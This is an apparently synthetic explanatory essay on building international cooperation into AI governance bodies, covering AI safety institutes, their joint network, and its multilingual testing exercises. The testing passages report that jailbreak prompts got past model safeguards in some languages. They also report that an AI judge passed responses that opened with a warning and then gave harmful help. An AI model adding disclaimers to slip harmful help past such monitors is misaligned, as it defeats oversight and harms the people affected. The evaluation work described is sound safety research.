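# Designing international cooperation into new technology governance bodies from the outset

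## What it means for a governance body to be international from the outset

A governance body is an organisation that sets, informs, applies or checks rules for a technology, whether or not it can compel anyone to follow them. Many such bodies belong to a single state. A legislature creates a medicines regulator or an aviation authority, and agreements with foreign counterparts come later, sometimes decades later. Other bodies have foreign members, foreign partners or shared methods from the day they open. Governments facing a new technology can build their own regulators and align them afterwards, or build common bodies from the start.

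Governments now face that choice again with artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026, twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. The signatories want members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

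Such an institution would enter a field that already has national rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares the rules of twenty jurisdictions that rank below the leading AI powers. Almost all address the same four functions, use similar terms and draw on the same few international reference points. They differ in nearly everything else, including how they decide which systems the rules cover.

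The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reasons for and against international coordination. AI systems can cause harm far from the country where they were built, firms can relocate to escape strict rules, and incompatible national standards can fragment markets. But coordination also constrains sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiments, and can require long negotiations between governments with different goals.

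### Kinds of body and what they can compel

"International body" covers organisations with very different powers. The table sets out five kinds.

| Kind of body | Example | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | EU AI Office | Firms in its market must supply documents, give evaluators access, correct or withdraw products, and pay fines |
| Standards body | International Organization for Standardization | Nothing by itself; a standard binds once a law or contract adopts it |
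| Treaty organisation | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Whatever its member states accepted in the treaty, such as inspections |
| Scientific panel | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Nothing; it supplies an agreed account of the evidence |
| Network of national offices | The network of AI safety institutes | Nothing; each member keeps the powers it has at home |

A regulator's powers usually cover only its own territory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts a domestic regulator, which imposes duties on developers and computing providers within its borders, with a treaty body that has authority to inspect in all signatory states. Inspection authority does not by itself include the power to punish. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) notes that the World Trade Organization (WTO) judges disputes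 centrally but leaves retaliation to the injured member. States typically obey the WTO's findings anyway, partly because open defiance damages their reputation.

AI safety institutes, in the last row of the table, are government technical bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers and that their three core functions were research, standards and cooperation.

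Formal powers can also be misleading. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) observes that a statute may create a duty but leave its operation to later rules, while voluntary guidance may describe a practice in detail but carry no penalty. Mandates and budgets determine whether anyone can carry out these commitments, including commitments to work with other countries.

### Five checks on the founding documents

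Built-in cooperation is cross-border work that founders write into a body's mandate, membership, budget or outputs at the start. To find it, one reads the statute, treaty, decree or charter that created the body and asks five questions:

- Mandate: does the text make work with other countries a task of the body, or merely permit it?
- Membership: do other states hold seats, or do they appear only as partners and guests?
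- Money and staff: who pays, and does the budget set aside funds or posts for joint work?
- Shared outputs: must the body produce something with its foreign counterparts, such as a common test, a joint report or a single register?
- Control of the terms: can one government alone rewrite the arrangement or end it?

Few bodies pass all five checks or fail all five, so cooperation can be built in to different degrees. The UK's institute, for example, included international coordination among its activities but relied on one government for funding. Control of the terms should carry the most weight, because a government that can rewrite the founding text on its own can also remove any international features covered by the other four checks.

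Graded checks of this sort have a precedent in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, in which Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored fifteen AI governance arrangements from 0 to 5. An arrangement got one point each for a budget, a secretariat, a published charter, voting rules and settled terms of membership. The EU's AI Act scored 5 and the network of AI safety institutes 3. WAICO, an organisation that China proposed in July 2025, scored 1. The score measures how much formal structure an arrangement has rather than how international it is, since the AI Act is the law of one region. WAICO's low score is still informative, because as of June 2026 its founding statement offered membership to any sovereign state without settling who would pay or who would decide.

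Three other arrangements resemble built-in cooperation but fail most of the checks. The first is a national or regional law with effects abroad. The EU's AI Act covers providers outside the EU if they supply AI systems to the European market or if organisations inside the EU use their systems' output (Gao Ya 高雅, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). A developer in Shenzhen or San Francisco may have to comply, but neither the Chinese nor the American government gets a vote on the rules.

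A national body can have global ambitions without being international. The US institute, for example, published a plan for global engagement on AI standards within its first year. Such a plan may take the institute's staff to many foreign meetings, but it gives other governments no say over the institute.

The remaining case is a network that regulators form years after they were founded. Its members may cooperate closely, and some such networks do excellent work. But each member already has its own statute and procedures, and an industry that has paid to comply with them, and the cooperation has to accommodate all three.

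### Three sequences

States can arrive at common governance by three routes, which differ in what already exists when they start to negotiate.

Under the national-first sequence, states write their own rules and build their own regulators before they agree on common ones. The regulation of medicines and banking developed this way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes something close to it for AI. The paper starts from domestic regulation and adds an international AI agency, an agreement on tracking AI chips (modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT) and a US-led project in which allies would train frontier models together. It argues for small steps because states will not leap straight to a full set of institutions but can build on what they already do.

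Under the international-first sequence, states create common rules or a common body before national rules have settled. The telegraph union of 1865 is an early example.

In the third sequence, states found national bodies at about the same time and link them while they are still young. The AI safety institutes took this route. The UK and the US announced theirs in November 2023, Japan followed in February 2024, and by October 2024 Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or a similar body. The institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (hereafter the Network). Because each institute answers to its own government, states give up very little, but the arrangement offers weak protection if a government changes its mind.

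Whichever route states take, they have two main tools for coordinating their rules. Harmonisation makes different states' rules or test methods the same or compatible. Mutual recognition means that one state accepts another's tests or approvals without repeating them. Either can exist without the other, since two institutes might use the same test but each insist on running it, or use different tests but accept each other's results because they trust each other's testers. States also have a commercial reason to want both. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warn in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that inconsistent national regulation could slow the spread of AI, since developers may be unwilling to export to countries whose rules are unsuitable or out of line with others.

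### Coordination problems and enforcement problems

How elaborate a common body needs to be depends on why states would fail to cooperate without it. Game theorists distinguish two reasons, each of which can be shown in a small table. In each cell, the first number is State A's gain and the second is State B's. The figures are illustrative.

In a coordination problem, states gain from choosing the same rule, and once they have, none gains by departing from it. For example, two governments might each have to choose a format for developers to report serious AI incidents.

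| | State B picks format X | State B picks format Y |
|---|---|---|
| **State A picks format X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **State A picks format Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the formats match, developers file one report and the governments can pool what they learn, but neither side gains if the formats differ. Once both use format X, State B's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it switched, so it has reason to keep to the agreement without an inspector. The difficulty is choosing a format in the first place, because State A prefers X and State B prefers Y, perhaps because each has firms that already use that format. Koremenos and colleagues call this a distribution problem, meaning that several agreements would work but the parties rank them differently. It can delay a bargain for years even when no one wants to cheat.

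In an enforcement problem, every state gains if all follow a rule, but each gains more by breaking it while the others comply. Suppose the same two governments promise to stop their developers from training models above a certain capability level until safety tests are ready.

| | State B keeps the promise | State B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State A breaks it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

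State A does better by cheating whatever State B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B complies, and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats. The same is true for State B, so both cheat and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had complied.

Repetition can rescue the agreement. Imagine that the two states face this choice every year and that a single breach ends cooperation for good. A state that keeps its promise receives 3 each year. A state that breaks it receives 4 once and 1 in every later year. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state places on next year's gain relative to this year's. Keeping the promise pays when

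3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. If the reward for cheating rises from 4 to 5, the threshold rises to 1/2. Koremenos and colleagues use this minimum weight as their measure of how severe an enforcement problem is. The calculation also assumes that each state can see what the other has done. Where it cannot, the threat of retaliation loses its force, and states have a reason to pay for a central body that collects information or inspects.

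Many issues involve both problems. Governments that wanted to protect the ozone layer had to agree on how far each would cut its emissions and then make sure that everyone did. Ho and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI when they match aims to functions. In their scheme, harmonising regulation requires common standards and help with applying them but no monitoring of compliance, while managing geopolitical risk requires monitoring and control over inputs such as chips.

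Koremenos and colleagues build on this distinction to argue that states deliberately design each institution to suit the problem it must solve. They look at five features: who may join, which issues the institution covers, how much it does centrally, how members vote and how easily the rules can change. A severe enforcement problem should lead to narrower membership and more central authority. Agreements on technical standards should be open to nearly everyone, because each new participant makes the standard more useful. Uncertainty about the facts should lead states to pool research. They also describe how the countries that generate most patents took intellectual property to the WTO because it offered better enforcement than the existing specialised UN organisation.

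Realists and constructivists both criticize the claim. Realists hold that international institutions do little more than reflect the power of their strongest members. Constructivists argue that institutions play an independent role in spreading norms, which a theory of deliberate design by states tends to miss. Koremenos and colleagues accept part of each objection and add that founders can misjudge their circumstances and that institutions adjust slowly afterwards. For example, Germany and Japan still lack permanent seats on the UN Security Council because of a decision made in 1944–45.

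That limit matters for new technologies because founders may not yet know which problem they have. Agreeing on how to test an AI model is mostly a coordination problem, which a network of offices without powers can reasonably address. But holding rival states to restrictions on dangerous development is an enforcement problem, and there seems little reason to expect the same network to solve it.

### Two hard cases: ICANN and the EU AI Office

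The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a test case for whether a body can do international work under national control. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2016) describes ICANN as a California-based nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses worldwide, maintains the codes and numbers that internet protocols use, and manages the root zone, the top level of the domain-name system. ICANN is clearly international in its mandate and shared outputs, since the whole internet relies on one root zone. Its membership is harder to judge because businesses and technical experts take part alongside governments.

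ICANN falls short on control of the terms. Until 2016 it did this work under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, the contract arguably gave NTIA more influence over ICANN than any other national government had, and NTIA could have extended it as far as September 2019. NTIA instead let the contract lapse on 1 October 2016, as its *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016) confirms. Four US states had sued to stop the change, which put the question of who would oversee a global function before a domestic court at the last moment. A federal judge in Texas refused to block the change.

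ICANN (2016) traced the commitment to end US oversight back to 1998. By that account, the founders always intended an international arrangement, but US oversight took eighteen years to end. ICANN therefore counts as partly international from the outset, although its contract with the US government gave that government a power no other had. Its incorporation in California matters less, since every organisation needs a legal home somewhere.

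Whether the EU AI Office counts as international depends on whether the observer is inside or outside the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed the Office inside one of the Commission's own departments. From within the EU, it is a strong common body for 27 states. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and require changes or withdrawal from the market, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

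Central enforcement makes a practical difference. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) contrasts central enforcement with EU data protection law, where 27 national authorities share the work and some have drawn criticism for limited resources and inconsistent decisions. The AI Act still leaves much of the enforcement on high-risk systems to national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their single point of contact.

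To Canada or South Korea, the Office looks like a foreign regulator. Its founding decision refers to a "global vocation" and lists international tasks, so the Office passes the check on mandate. But those tasks include "promoting the Union approach to trustworthy AI", which is closer to advocacy than to joint rule-making. No state outside the EU has a seat. The Office's money comes from an EU programme, many of its staff were redeployed from within the Commission, and the Commission may revise its own decision. The Office cooperates with countries outside the EU largely through technical partnerships with other institutes and through the Network, where it represents the EU.

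## Why the AI safety institutes were given international duties

Most of the EU AI Office's partners in the Network are AI safety institutes that each belong to a single government. Governments created these institutes between November 2023 and November 2025, and nearly all of the founding texts include working with foreign counterparts, even though the institutes are national bodies. The governments stated some of their reasons, and analysts have inferred others from dates, wording and what each government stood to gain.

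### The founding texts

The British institute began as a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, which the UK government announced in April 2023 and which received an initial £100 million. On 2 November 2023, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out three functions: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and exchanging information with policymakers, companies, academics, the public and international partners. The third included giving test results to other countries where companies would deploy the models, as long as the institute could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

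The institute passes the check on mandate because the government made information exchange one of its tasks, although the channels were to be voluntary. It also does fairly well on shared outputs, because it would house the secretariat for a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI, which later became the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, would chair the writing group, and countries that attended the summit would send representatives to an advisory panel.

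The institute was national on the other three checks. No foreign government had a seat on it. The UK promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could still show that it needed the money. The founding text was a policy paper rather than a statute or treaty, so any later British government could change the mandate by itself.

On the day the institute opened, leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies at Bletchley to discuss testing. The chair's statement of the agreement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), covers much more joint work than the institute's own founding paper. The governments planned to share test results with countries where a model would be used, explore staff exchanges, and work towards shared test methods and eventually shared standards. Each government had a growing role in ensuring that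 outside evaluators tested models developed in its own country. The UK added that its institute would help other countries build their own capability.

The session created no body, so it left questions of membership, money and control open. Almost every commitment is something governments "plan" to do, with no deadline and nobody to report to. At the time, the British institute had not yet reached its first milestone, which was to build an evaluation process, so the governments were discussing shared methods before their institutes had national ones to defend.

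The US had announced its own institute at the summit a day earlier, as Sandle and Shepardson (2023) reported in *US to launch its own AI safety institute*. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the institute would sit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and work with similar institutes "in ally and partner nations" to "align and coordinate" their efforts. Its mandate therefore included international cooperation, but only with allies and partners.

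The institute's strategic vision, released on 21 May 2024, aimed to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support "institutions, communities, and coordination around AI safety". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* listed weak global coordination among the problems the institute should address. It also announced a meeting of institutes near San Francisco later that year and promised "public deliverables" from the future network, but did not name any. The United States funded the institute, no other state had a seat, and the institute existed at the president's direction, so a later administration could redirect it without asking its partners.

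Japan's institute opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body. In *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024), the economy ministry, METI, listed three provisional responsibilities: researching standards for safety evaluation, working on evaluation methods, and collaborating with foreign institutes such as those of the US and the UK. By June 2024 the institute had gone further, adopting the principle that its activities should be in harmony with those of related organisations at home and abroad (*AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, Japan AI Safety Institute, 2024).

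One early piece of work was a Japan–US "crosswalk", which maps Japan's AI guidelines for business onto NIST's framework for managing AI risks. It shows companies where the two overlap without changing either, so it is a modest step towards harmonisation. Japan passes the check on mandate and partly passes the one on shared outputs. A council of Japanese ministries and agencies, with no foreign members, oversees its institute. In July 2026 the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) still listed building international consensus as one of its three roles.

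The UK and the US then put their partnership in writing. The official summary of their memorandum of 1 April 2024, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (UK government, 2024), lists five intentions. The two institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluation, including methods and infrastructure, and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would also collaborate on research, explore staff exchanges, and share information as far as national laws and contracts allowed. Both governments intended to seek similar arrangements with other countries.

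The joint test was the first for which any of the institutes had set a minimum number. Choosing a public model was cautious, since neither side would have to share a company's confidential system. The summary mentions no joint budget, and it says only that the parties "intend" to do what it describes.

The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) is the last of the early texts. The same ten countries and the EU that had met the companies at Bletchley signed it on 21 May 2024. They said they would try to promote "complementarity and interoperability" in their technical methods, meaning that the methods should fit together without having to be identical. Possible steps included jointly creating tests and data sets, sharing technical resources, and monitoring harms and incidents. They also declared a "shared ambition" to develop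 an international network "among key partners".

Measured against the five checks, the Seoul text sets out a common purpose and a list of possible outputs, but it provides no money, staff, secretariat or rule for deciding who counts as a key partner. The UK government's announcement, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, made the text sound firmer by describing it as an agreement that "has committed nations to work together".

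### The institutes side by side

Governments kept founding institutes after Seoul. The table covers seven, leaving out the EU AI Office, which is a regulator.

| Institute | Start | Host body | Budget or staff | International duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2 November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £100 million at first, then the 2024–25 level each year to 2030 | Share findings with partners; house the report's secretariat |
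| US | Announced 1 November 2023 | NIST | $10 million for 2024–25 | Align work with institutes in allied and partner nations |
| Japan | 14 February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear | Collaborate with foreign institutes |
| Singapore | Designated May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million set-up grant from 2022 | Government partnership with the UK institute on testing |
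| Canada | 12 November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years | Office for international partners; projects with other institutes |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | 10 ETRI staff plus secondees; about 20 more planned | Represent the country abroad; join the Network |
| Australia | Announced 25 November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million over four years | Work with the Network and with individual governments |

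The figure for the American budget comes from Araujo and colleagues, who also put the institute's staff at around a dozen in October 2024. They give the British budget as £100 million until 2030, but the founding paper describes that sum as the initial investment, with annual funding to follow. Singapore's grant appears in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The grant predates the Singapore centre's work as a safety institute, and in September 2024 nobody outside knew how much of it remained.

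Of the institutes in the table, Canada's comes closest to passing the check on money and staff for international work, although all the money is Canadian. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) provided for a dedicated office to oversee research and deal with international partners. The government also set aside one stream of government-directed research partly for projects with other institutes, and opened another stream to both Canadian and foreign experts.

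The Korea Times (2024) reported that South Korea's institute began as a follow-up to the Seoul summit, with plans to join the Network. Australia's institute came later. The Australian government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025) names the Network among the institute's partners, but Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, reports that only A$3.5 million was available in the first financial year. An institute with that budget can join a shared test more easily than it can lead one.

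### Reasons the governments gave

Governments most prominently cited the technology's global reach. The UK government called AI's risks "inherently global in nature". The arrangement at Bletchley also reflected how few countries develop frontier models, though most use them. Eight of the ten companies at the session on testing had their headquarters in the US. The other two were Mistral AI, which was French, and Google DeepMind, which was based in London but had an American parent. Governments such as Canada's or Australia's could expect little access to an unreleased model unless an American or British office, or the company itself, chose to help.

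This accounts well for the promise to share results with countries where a model will be used. It also explains why states without large developers wanted cooperation, but not why the US did. In May 2024, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said she wanted societies "that uphold human rights, safety, and trust" to write the rules for AI. She presented cooperation with allies as a way to achieve that, so for the US an international duty was partly a means of choosing partners.

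Expertise was also scarce. The UK government noted in its founding paper that only a few private organisations evaluated the most advanced systems and that outsiders could not verify the companies' own results. The Bletchley statement and the UK–US memorandum both include plans to exchange staff, which governments would have had less reason to make if every country had enough specialists. Japan described its institute as "not an R&D organization". Araujo and colleagues inferred from this that it would use evaluations that others had developed. They expected much the same of Canada and the EU, and found that only the UK had published significant work on concrete evaluations by October 2024.

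A shortage of experts can also hinder cooperation, since institutes may recruit from the same small pool. The Centre for Future Generations found that the US institute had hired its head of AI safety within 74 days of being set up, while the EU AI Office still had no head for its safety unit after 104 days.

The UK was equally open about a national motive. Its founding paper aimed to make the country a "global hub" for safety research and so deepen its "stake in this strategically important technology". In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, repeated the phrase "global hub", and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, predicted that the institute would be "an international standard bearer". South Korea later adopted a similar ambition for its region. *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* describes the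 country's institute, Korea AISI, as a global hub "representing the Asia-Pacific region" and lists helping Korean AI companies compete and expand abroad among the institute's aims.

A hub needs other institutes to connect to it, so a government that wants influence has good reason to give its institute international work. It also has reason to want those institutes to use its methods. The Centre for Future Generations infers that this rivalry led more countries to set up institutes, because each wanted to shape international governance according to its own vision.

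### Reasons that analysts infer

Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, describe a "Bletchley effect", in which the British launch led other governments to found their own institutes. Donelan made the same argument at Seoul, though she had an obvious interest in its being true. The countries that followed provide better evidence. Japan named the British and American institutes as partners in its founding release, and a later briefing from the Foreign Press Center Japan (2025) traced the model to the Bletchley summit. Canada's innovation minister first signalled an interest in an institute while at Bletchley, according to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet.

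Imitation can explain why the later mandates look alike, but not why the British one included an international duty. It also fits some cases poorly. Singapore, for example, gave a new title to a centre dating from 2022 instead of building a new one. No one has published a proper study of these decisions, so the case for imitation rests largely on the order of events. Araujo and colleagues left why the institutes emerged outside the scope of their work, and the Centre for Future Generations left open why the institutes have the goals they do.

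Summits may have had a similar influence, because hosts and guests both want something to announce. The timing of several announcements is consistent with this. The UK and the US presented their institutes at Bletchley. On the opening day of the Seoul summit, the US published its strategic vision and eleven parties signed the statement of intent. South Korea promised an institute within the year on the same day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*. Canada launched its institute shortly before the Network's first meeting.

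Summits seem to have affected when governments acted and how they worded their promises, although Japan opened its institute between summits and Australia waited eighteen months after signing at Seoul. Summits probably also encouraged promises that governments could agree on quickly, which would help explain why the Seoul text is so loose.

The duties also required governments to give up little sovereignty. The British institute would not decide whether a company could release a model, or certify any system as safe, so it had no such powers to hand to foreign bodies. Araujo and colleagues connect the institutes' technical focus with a wish to move quickly, avoid political friction and work more widely with other centres at home and abroad. But the lack of powers does not appear in any of the founding texts as a reason for cooperating, and the EU also signed the Seoul statement although its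 AI Office has legal powers. Weak powers probably made the duties easier to accept without being the reason for them.

The evidence is thinnest for the idea that companies wanted to avoid a different test in every country. Governments promised "consistent approaches" at Bletchley with ten companies present. Yet when seven of those companies praised the new British institute in its launch announcement, none asked for a single test or for mutual recognition. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, came closest by calling for close collaboration among governments. Araujo and colleagues point out that companies would like fewer separate requirements but may not want several governments to share their confidential data. The UK–US memorandum was compatible with both concerns, because it made information-sharing subject to contracts and used a public model for the joint test.

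The global use of a few countries' AI models and the shortage of people who could test them best explain what the duties contain. Imitation and summits help explain when the duties appeared and why they resemble each other. So many governments agreed within a year because the duties were easy to take on, which is also a reason not to infer too much from their agreement.

### National offices that linked up early

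A sceptic could say it is generous to call this cooperation "built-in". Each institute answered to one government, which also funded it. The statement of intent came six months after the first institutes were set up, and the Network first met six months after that. On this view, the institutes were ordinary national bodies that formed an international group afterwards, much as older regulators have done.

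The sceptic is right about membership, money and control. None of the seven founding arrangements gave another state a seat or a vote, and even Canada's international office depends on a Canadian budget. The history of the EU AI Office also supports the objection. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the European Commission designed the office mainly to apply the AI Act, and gave it the duties of a safety institute only when governments announced the network.

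The objection is weaker when applied to the institutes' mandates. The British, American and Japanese governments all included international work in their first descriptions of their institutes. By the day the UK launched its institute, it had also agreed partnerships with the US institute and the government of Singapore. The delay before the Network was also short, and its importance depends on how far the institutes' practices had become fixed in the meantime. In May 2024 the American institute had existed for about six months and Canada's had not opened. Few of the institutes had settled procedures, and no industry had spent years complying with any one institute's tests.

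The founding texts therefore support the third sequence, in which national bodies are linked while young, most clearly for the UK, the US and Japan. The order is partly reversed for the later institutes. Canada and South Korea planned theirs with the Network in mind, and Australia announced its own when the Network was already a year old. Australia's case looks more like the international-first sequence, except that the Network had no power to require anything of it.

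## What the institutes have produced together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has no power over its members. It began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They signed no treaty. The Network's *Mission statement* (2024) called it a "forum" and said that members would set joint priorities "in line with our mandates", so each institute could do only what its own government already allowed.

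The members chose four priorities: advancing research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, building common best practices for testing, developing shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and sharing information and tools with countries at all levels of development. All four are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member could share nothing without breaking its commitments.

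### A forum without its own staff or money

The mission statement does not provide for a secretariat, budget or voting rules. Shortly before the launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the Network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They considered it more a gathering of separate bodies than a body in its own right.

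They proposed to change that with three tiers of membership. Core members, which would have established institutes, would vote and lead working groups. Associate members would join the groups without a vote, and observers such as companies and universities would advise on particular projects. A small secretariat would have permanent representatives from the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and other core members would take turns serving alongside them. Joint funding would pay for the secretariat and help members with few resources take part.

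The members have announced no such secretariat or fund. The UK government says the UK became Network Coordinator in December 2025. This gives the work a centre but makes it depend on one member. Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, reported more than $11 million at the launch for research into AI-generated content, but that was a grant for one subject, not a budget for the Network. Guey and colleagues' score of 3 out of 5 for the Network's formal structure looks generous on this evidence.

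### Three joint exercises

The members have worked together mostly on testing. They have run three joint exercises, all mainly to compare methods rather than to judge the models.

| | Pilot | Languages | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore (leaks and fraud), UK (cybersecurity) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Two for leaks and fraud, two for cybersecurity, all unnamed |
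| Material | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts; two cybersecurity benchmarks | 156 tasks in each of nine languages; 119 cybersecurity tasks |
| Scoring of the main tests | Automatic | One AI judge, checked by people | Two AI judges, checked by people |

### One model, three scores

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 asks questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. MMMLU covers fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. This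 mattered little because the pilot was a study of how the three teams test models.

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore institutes used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 89.9 percent, compared with 94.8 for the UK and 96.4 for the US. The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how each program extracted the final answer from the model's text and to how much text the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

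A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose a model solves 96 of 100 problems. Institute A sets a generous limit on response length, and its scoring program takes the last number in each response as the answer, so A reports 96 percent. Institute B sets a shorter limit, which cuts off four correct solutions before they reach the answer. B's program also requires an exact match, so it twice rejects "$18.00" where the answer key has "18". B reports 90 percent. The numbers are invented, but the institutes found both of these causes, and the gap is about the same size as Singapore's correction.

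The results on SQuAD2.0 differed for another reason: the institutes had chosen to prompt the model differently.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned for this benchmark | 82.7 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall. In this kind of test, precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced. The formula is

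F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model replies "Paris", it scores 1. If it replies "Delegates met in Paris", recall is still 1, but precision falls to 1/4 and the score to 0.4. A model that knows the answer can therefore gain a lot from an instruction to be brief. The American institute changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so its result does not show which change helped more.

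The British and American scores had margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points, too small to explain a gap of 9.4. If the two governments had agreed to act on any model that scored above 80, the American score would have required action but the British score would not. For a common threshold to work, both governments would also have needed to run the test in the same way.

Only the American institute ran the MMMLU test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had written all its reasoning examples in English, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers, and the next exercise used them.

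### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

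A third AI model then judged whether each response was acceptable. Members had their own speakers of each language check its verdicts, and the human verdict counted where the two differed. On average, one model gave acceptable responses 85.1 percent of the time and the other 73.7 percent. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half the jailbreak attempts acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

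The disagreements between the AI judge and the human annotators are probably the most useful result. The disagreement rate exceeded 5 percent in six of the ten languages and reached 15.0 percent in Telugu and 18.9 percent in Japanese. Most often, the response opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. In one case, someone asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model explained what the sample would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge passed the response, but the human annotator failed it for enabling the test.

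Native speakers also found a legal problem that no translation could fix. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's annotators, who were assessing the Cantonese responses, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The same test can therefore need different grading criteria in different countries.

The figures are limited because they come from a single run in each language and most languages had few annotators. In a smaller cybersecurity strand, the UK ran Mistral Large on a public benchmark and one from France, with ten attempts at each task, while Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This strand mainly showed the benefit of preparation. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) records that the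 members agreed on their prompting before they started, unlike in the pilot, and that this made the later review faster.

### Agents that leak, cheat and give up

The largest exercise tested AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task in several steps. Nine of the ten members took part. The US did not, although the cybersecurity strand used American code for one benchmark.

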